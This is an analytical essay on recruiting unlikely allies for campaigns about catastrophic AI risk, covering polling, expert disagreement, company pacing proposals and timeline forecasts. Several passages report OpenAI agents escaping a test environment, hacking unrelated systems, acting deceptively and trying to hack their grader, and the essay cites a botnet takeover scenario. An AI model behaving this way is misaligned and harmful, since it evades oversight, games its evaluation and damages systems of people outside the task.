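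In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious compared messages about catastrophic AI risk in focus groups of conservatives and liberals, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. The July script cited warnings from Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as grounds for concern. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

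In August the firm replaced the three executives with an account of a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its isolated test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. They no longer thought the danger was far-fetched, and Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect".

The comparison is suggestive, but each round had different participants, and the firm also changed other parts of the script. Conservatives may have disliked the executives, or suspected them of hype even though calling their own product dangerous seems to go against their interests. The Blaze Media article suggests that Altman and Amodei may be hyping AI when they predict mass unemployment, since a machine that could replace every worker would be worth a fortune to investors.

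Toscano and Stone tested statements by well-known people but removed the names. Sixty per cent of voters agreed with Pope Leo XIV's statement that AI's builders must cultivate "moral discernment", 44 per cent with Hawley's, 35 per cent with Sacks's and 32 per cent with Andreessen's. These figures measure agreement with the statements rather than the influence of the speakers, and the Pope's statement was easy to accept. Showing half the sample the same quotations with names attached would have revealed whether the Pope's name increased agreement.

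Their survey also included a randomised experiment in which each person considered a candidate from one party with one position on AI. Trump voters said they would be more likely to support a Republican who wanted to make AI companies liable for harming children. This suggests that a Republican who votes to regulate AI has less to fear from his own voters than Roy McDonald had in New York. However, people are poor at predicting their own votes, and child safety is a much easier subject to win support on than superintelligence.

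### What critics say about the coalitions

In *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic*, Dellinger (2026) suggests that the November statement attracted such varied names partly because it was too vague for anyone to object to. Torres, who in September had complained about the safety movement's publicity, signed it alongside several of the movement's leaders. In *‘Not a safe AI company’*, Constantin (2026) reports that Hendrycks presented the signatories' differences as a strength, saying that they "disagree on almost everything" but recognise the danger of a company that thinks its own dominance serves the greater good.

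Dellinger makes a good point. The November statement had the most ideologically varied signatories of the four documents but contained nothing legislators could enact. The May letter had only conservative organisers but named a measure that Trump could have ordered. Olson and Boies also disagreed about most of politics, but agreed on exactly what they wanted a court to do.

Some people who work on AI safety worry about what their new allies say. Miller told the National Conservatism Conference that AI developers were "traitors to our nation", and he listed rationalists, a community that includes many early safety researchers, among those who want to replace God with a machine. Kaj Sotala, who commented on the forum where Miller posted the speech, had hoped to welcome an appeal to conservative values but objected that anyone who believed Miller would discount the people who had worked hardest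 on the problem. Miller replied that moral stigma was the main tool available and that much technical safety work merely helps AI companies look responsible.

Allies may also make weak arguments. A Blaze Media writer reports that Bannon readily tells journalists that AI data centres are draining the country's aquifers. The writer puts their share of American freshwater use at only about 0.2 per cent, though he sells AI tools and so has a reason to play down the problem. If his figure is right, a scientist who appears beside Bannon to discuss extinction may have to spend part of the interview correcting Bannon's claim about water.

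## Where the AI case differs from the earlier campaigns

Koop, Colson and Olson campaigned against harms that were already happening to identifiable people, whereas campaigners against AI catastrophe want laws to prevent something that has never happened. Because of this and other differences, some kinds of unlikely allies are less useful for warnings about AI than they were in the earlier campaigns, and others are more useful.

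### A forecast instead of victims

Victims such as Wayne McLaren, the cigarette model who died of lung cancer, made the earlier causes vivid. AI catastrophe has no comparable victims, and the public is not very worried about it. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* cites research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, in which people ranked existential risk lowest among their concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships.

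Koop's AIDS report also relied on a projection, but AIDS had already killed thousands. Some events now support warnings about AI too. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them.

The incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues that agents with the same faults and greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of such agents could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The agents' abilities will probably keep growing, but their faults are less certain to persist, since developers are trying to correct them.

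People who can explain such incidents are therefore more useful to campaigners than people who are merely famous. In the Engagious focus groups, too, an account of a real incident seemed to persuade people more than warnings from AI executives.

### Nobody to meet

Some unlikely allies in the earlier campaigns knew people those campaigns were meant to help. Rob Portman had a gay son, and Prison Fellowship's volunteers had spent time with prisoners. An AI catastrophe would threaten everyone, so a doubtful voter has no particular group to get to know. People do use chatbots, but a helpful assistant is more likely to reassure than alarm them.

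Jeffrey Ladish, a former security engineer at Anthropic, talks to strangers in bars, airports and Ubers. He tells them he is an AI researcher and thinks "we might all die", and he says they usually want to hear more. Such conversations might work, but Ladish can only describe a fear, and the clearest evidence from Kalla and Broockman's canvassing experiments was for hearing about the experiences of someone from the group concerned.

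Other groups are paying to reach the audiences of established presenters. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British non-profit, got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration got 1.6 million. Views don't show whether anyone changed their mind, and the presenter may not have been persuaded either. Hank Green, whose science channel ran an episode that ControlAI sponsored, said that he leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

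Because personal contact can't persuade people in the AI case, campaigners depend more on messengers the audience already trusts, which makes unlikely allies more valuable. The support these allies win may not last as long, as the recent fall in Republican support for same-sex marriage suggests.

### Experts who disagree

Koop could cite settled science on smoking and cancer, but experts have not reached that kind of agreement about the dangers of AI. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, most experts in universities and industry say there is no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. They think the forecasts overestimate today's technology and ignore how complicated the real world is. The article appeared soon after the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026, so later incidents may have changed some minds. The reported view also concerns only imminent danger,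 and an expert can think current models are harmless and still worry about their successors.

Koop warned the public about second-hand smoke in 1986, while the Tobacco Institute was still disputing the evidence. But the institute had a product to protect. Many people who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe have no such interest, so campaigners can't dismiss them as they could the institute.

Pastors and broadcasters can't settle a scientific disagreement, however surprising their signatures are. They can tell their followers that the issue deserves attention, but that is a smaller role than Koop's. A sceptical researcher who changed his mind would be a much more valuable ally.

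In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society but doubt many forecasts of explosive progress. They have founded a research organisation, STABL, partly to test those forecasts. It plans to check regularly whether AI agents can carry out open-ended AI research. So far, expert reviewers have rejected the papers that agents produced. If later agents succeed, the news will come from researchers who had doubted it, and the public will have better reason to believe them than to believe a company announcing its own success.

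### Company leaders who warn about their own product

Cigarette companies denied for decades that their product was dangerous. Anthropic, by contrast, told prospective investors in a leaked prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and the same document set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

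People disagree about whether Amodei is arguing against his own interest. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that nobody can read Amodei's essay neutrally. Readers will find it responsible or find "more hucksterdom", depending on what they already think of him. Karpf believes that Amodei means what he says, but argues that the proposals would all benefit Anthropic and that Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public". The prospectus is weak evidence because companies that sell shares must disclose serious risks, and investors can sue if they don't.

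Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence than warnings. OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its most capable models in September 2026, and says this came at "a real competitive cost". *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company sought stricter rules after its own cybersecurity incidents. A sceptic can reply that a large company can afford to comply with rules that would put a small one out of business.

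All this makes a defector's task harder. David Goerlitz contradicted the tobacco industry that had paid him, but a former Anthropic researcher who says that AI could kill everyone largely agrees with his former boss. Former staff can add more by revealing whether a company acts on its own warnings. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

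Such things are hard for outsiders to learn even when a company invites them in. METR's evaluators were given unusual access for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but they disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers.

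People with no ties to the AI companies also become more valuable. Political groups with industry backing accuse safety advocates of promoting rules that favour Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, worries from the other side that many advocates are "too cozy with AI companies". It would be hard to make either charge convincingly against a Baptist minister or a teachers' union.

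### Demands that are still changing

The earlier campaigners could usually name a specific next demand, such as a warning label, a brochure in every letterbox, a shorter sentence for a specific crime or a marriage licence. People who warn about AI have demands ranging from safety tests to an immediate halt to work on superintelligence, and company leaders have added their own proposals.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limiting how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that these limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards.

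OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would have a lower score. Four days later, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's figures and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but he thought perplexity had serious drawbacks as a limit.

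Kaplan's main objection was that the score covers only the first stage of training. Models learn to solve science problems and write code in a second stage, reinforcement learning. A company that had reached its limit could therefore keep making its models more capable through the second stage. He also thought companies could easily game the measure. Both companies now accept some kind of limit in principle, but they have not agreed on how to measure it.

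In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks for legislation instead. The table compares the main proposals from autumn 2026.

| Proposal | Main request | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September | Outside evaluators and independent board oversight | The companies |
| Amodei, November | Risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside companies, and limits on the speed of progress | Government, through a new law |
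| OpenAI, November | Shared limits on capability, with safeguards required at each step | Not specified |
| Kapoor and colleagues, November | Reformed institutions and a society better able to withstand AI's harms | Many different bodies |

Amodei compared his evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf objected that the government requires banks to have supervisors, and that evaluators with desks at Anthropic would either be paid by the company or soon apply for jobs there. A law could require the evaluators, but it would not necessarily make them independent of the company.

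Amodei also disagrees with many people who share his fears, because he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He says an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

The earlier campaigns' demands were less settled at the time than they seem now. Koop moved from labels to advertising limits to a smoke-free society, and prison reformers never agreed on how many people should be in prison. Both made progress by asking for one thing at a time from someone who could grant it. AI campaigners could do the same with mandatory testing, which a legislator might support whether he put the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent or 50 per cent.

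An unlikely ally can do little to protect a nervous politician until there is a specific request to endorse. Edwin Meese's signature could reassure Republican legislators because the principles he signed covered their bills. OpenAI's proposal does not name a first limit, an inspector or a penalty, so an ally who endorsed it would be endorsing a principle without a bill.

### States, Washington and Beijing

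Massachusetts could let same-sex couples marry while Ohio refused, and legislators elsewhere could see that nothing terrible followed. Texas's prison reforms offered similar reassurance. A state can't run a comparable trial with the most advanced AI, because people can use a model anywhere, and an escaped model would not stay within the state.

States still have more power than this suggests. Most of the leading American developers are based in California, so a California law can reach them wherever their customers live. The Institute for Security and Technology describes an OpenAI plan from June 2026 to build a federal framework out of recent and pending state laws, including ones from California, New York and Illinois. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote that OpenAI would keep supporting state bills until Congress passed mandatory national rules.

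Federal officials can sometimes act without Congress. In June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of a new model, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Anthropic had already withdrawn access to two of its models because of a Commerce Department directive. A single ally whom the commerce secretary trusts might therefore achieve more, and sooner, than a friendly state legislature.

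American laws don't bind Chinese laboratories, and allies who are trusted in the United States have little influence abroad. Steve Bannon can vouch for a cause to Trump's supporters but not to officials in Beijing, who would need to hear from someone in their own system. In the United States, the most useful recruit might be a Republican known for hostility to China, because fear of losing to China is the accelerationists' best argument against regulation. Amodei shares some of that fear and opposes stopping AI development partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. But he also wants talks with China and has praised the White House for setting up a hotline to report AI incidents.

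### How much time there is

Maine's voters rejected same-sex marriage in 2009 and approved it in 2012, but human extinction would rule out any second attempt. This difference is easy to overstate, because many of the earlier defeats were final for the people who died or served their sentences while campaigners tried again. AI campaigners can also try again after a defeat, as long as the catastrophe has not happened. For example, Trump cancelled an order on voluntary testing in May 2026 and signed a similar one twelve days later.

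Delay also does permanent harm. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to speed up such cures. There is strong reason for caution because a catastrophe would be irreversible, but legislators still have to judge how much delay is worth accepting.

It does make speed more important when choosing allies. The table compares how long the earlier campaigns took with two forecasts of when AI could replace the best human AI researchers.

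| Campaign | From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | Koop's report, October 1986 | Congress orders the national mailing, December 1987 | 1.2 |
| Smoking | Koop's first report, February 1982 | Law on rotating warning labels, October 1984 | 2.6 |
| Marriage | Olson and Boies's lawsuit, May 2009 | *Obergefell*, June 2015 | 6.1 |
| Criminal justice | Launch of Right on Crime, December 2010 | First Step Act, December 2018 | 8.0 |
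| Smoking | Koop's first report, February 1982 | Congress lets the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco, June 2009 | 27.3 |
| Criminal justice | Colson founds Prison Fellowship, 1976 | First Step Act, December 2018 | about 42 |
| AI, forecast of November 2026 | December 2026 | Likely at some point in 2027 | up to 1.1 |
| AI, Kokotajlo's forecast of August 2026 | December 2026 | Even chance before 2029 | 2.1 |

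Koop got a brochure and a set of labels within three years, while the broader changes took between six years and four decades. The starting dates are debatable. Marriage equality took 26 years instead of six if the count begins with Andrew Sullivan's 1989 essay. Geoffrey Hinton began his warnings about AI in 2023, so the AI campaign will already have had more than four years by the end of 2027. These intervals also don't show that the allies made anything happen sooner.

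The November forecast comes from Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They define the threshold as the point where a company would rather have its research done entirely by AI than by the best human team working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and METR's guess that AI accounts for roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. Outsiders can't check most of the evidence that METR found most persuasive, because of the redactions.

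The same forecasters have changed their minds quickly. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario *AI 2027*, a figure they later raised to 75. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely moved. By November they had moved their forecasts much earlier, and new evidence could make them later again. They also assumed in November that nobody would deliberately slow development by much, so a successful campaign could make that forecast wrong.

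Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but its effects on society to arrive more slowly, because people and organisations take time to change. For example, AI might make drug discovery much faster, but the drugs would still need years of clinical trials. Two of them argued earlier, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, that even transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet are "normal" in this sense. Kapoor and colleagues criticise some of the AI industry's fiercest opponents for assuming, as the industry's chief executives do, that capabilities alone will decide what happens.

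If they are right, campaigners have time for the slow work that Pat Nolan did over lunches in Washington. Campaigners would also need different allies. Someone would have to persuade hospitals, regulators and professional bodies to change how they work, and a respected doctor or judge could do that better than Bannon.

The slower view is less reassuring about the attack that Amodei describes, because a hospital can take ten years to adopt a new system but a botnet does not need anyone to adopt it. Kapoor and colleagues want better defences against such harms and call resilience the most neglected of them. A campaign for stronger defences could start before the forecasters agree, and it could recruit people who think talk of extinction is nonsense.
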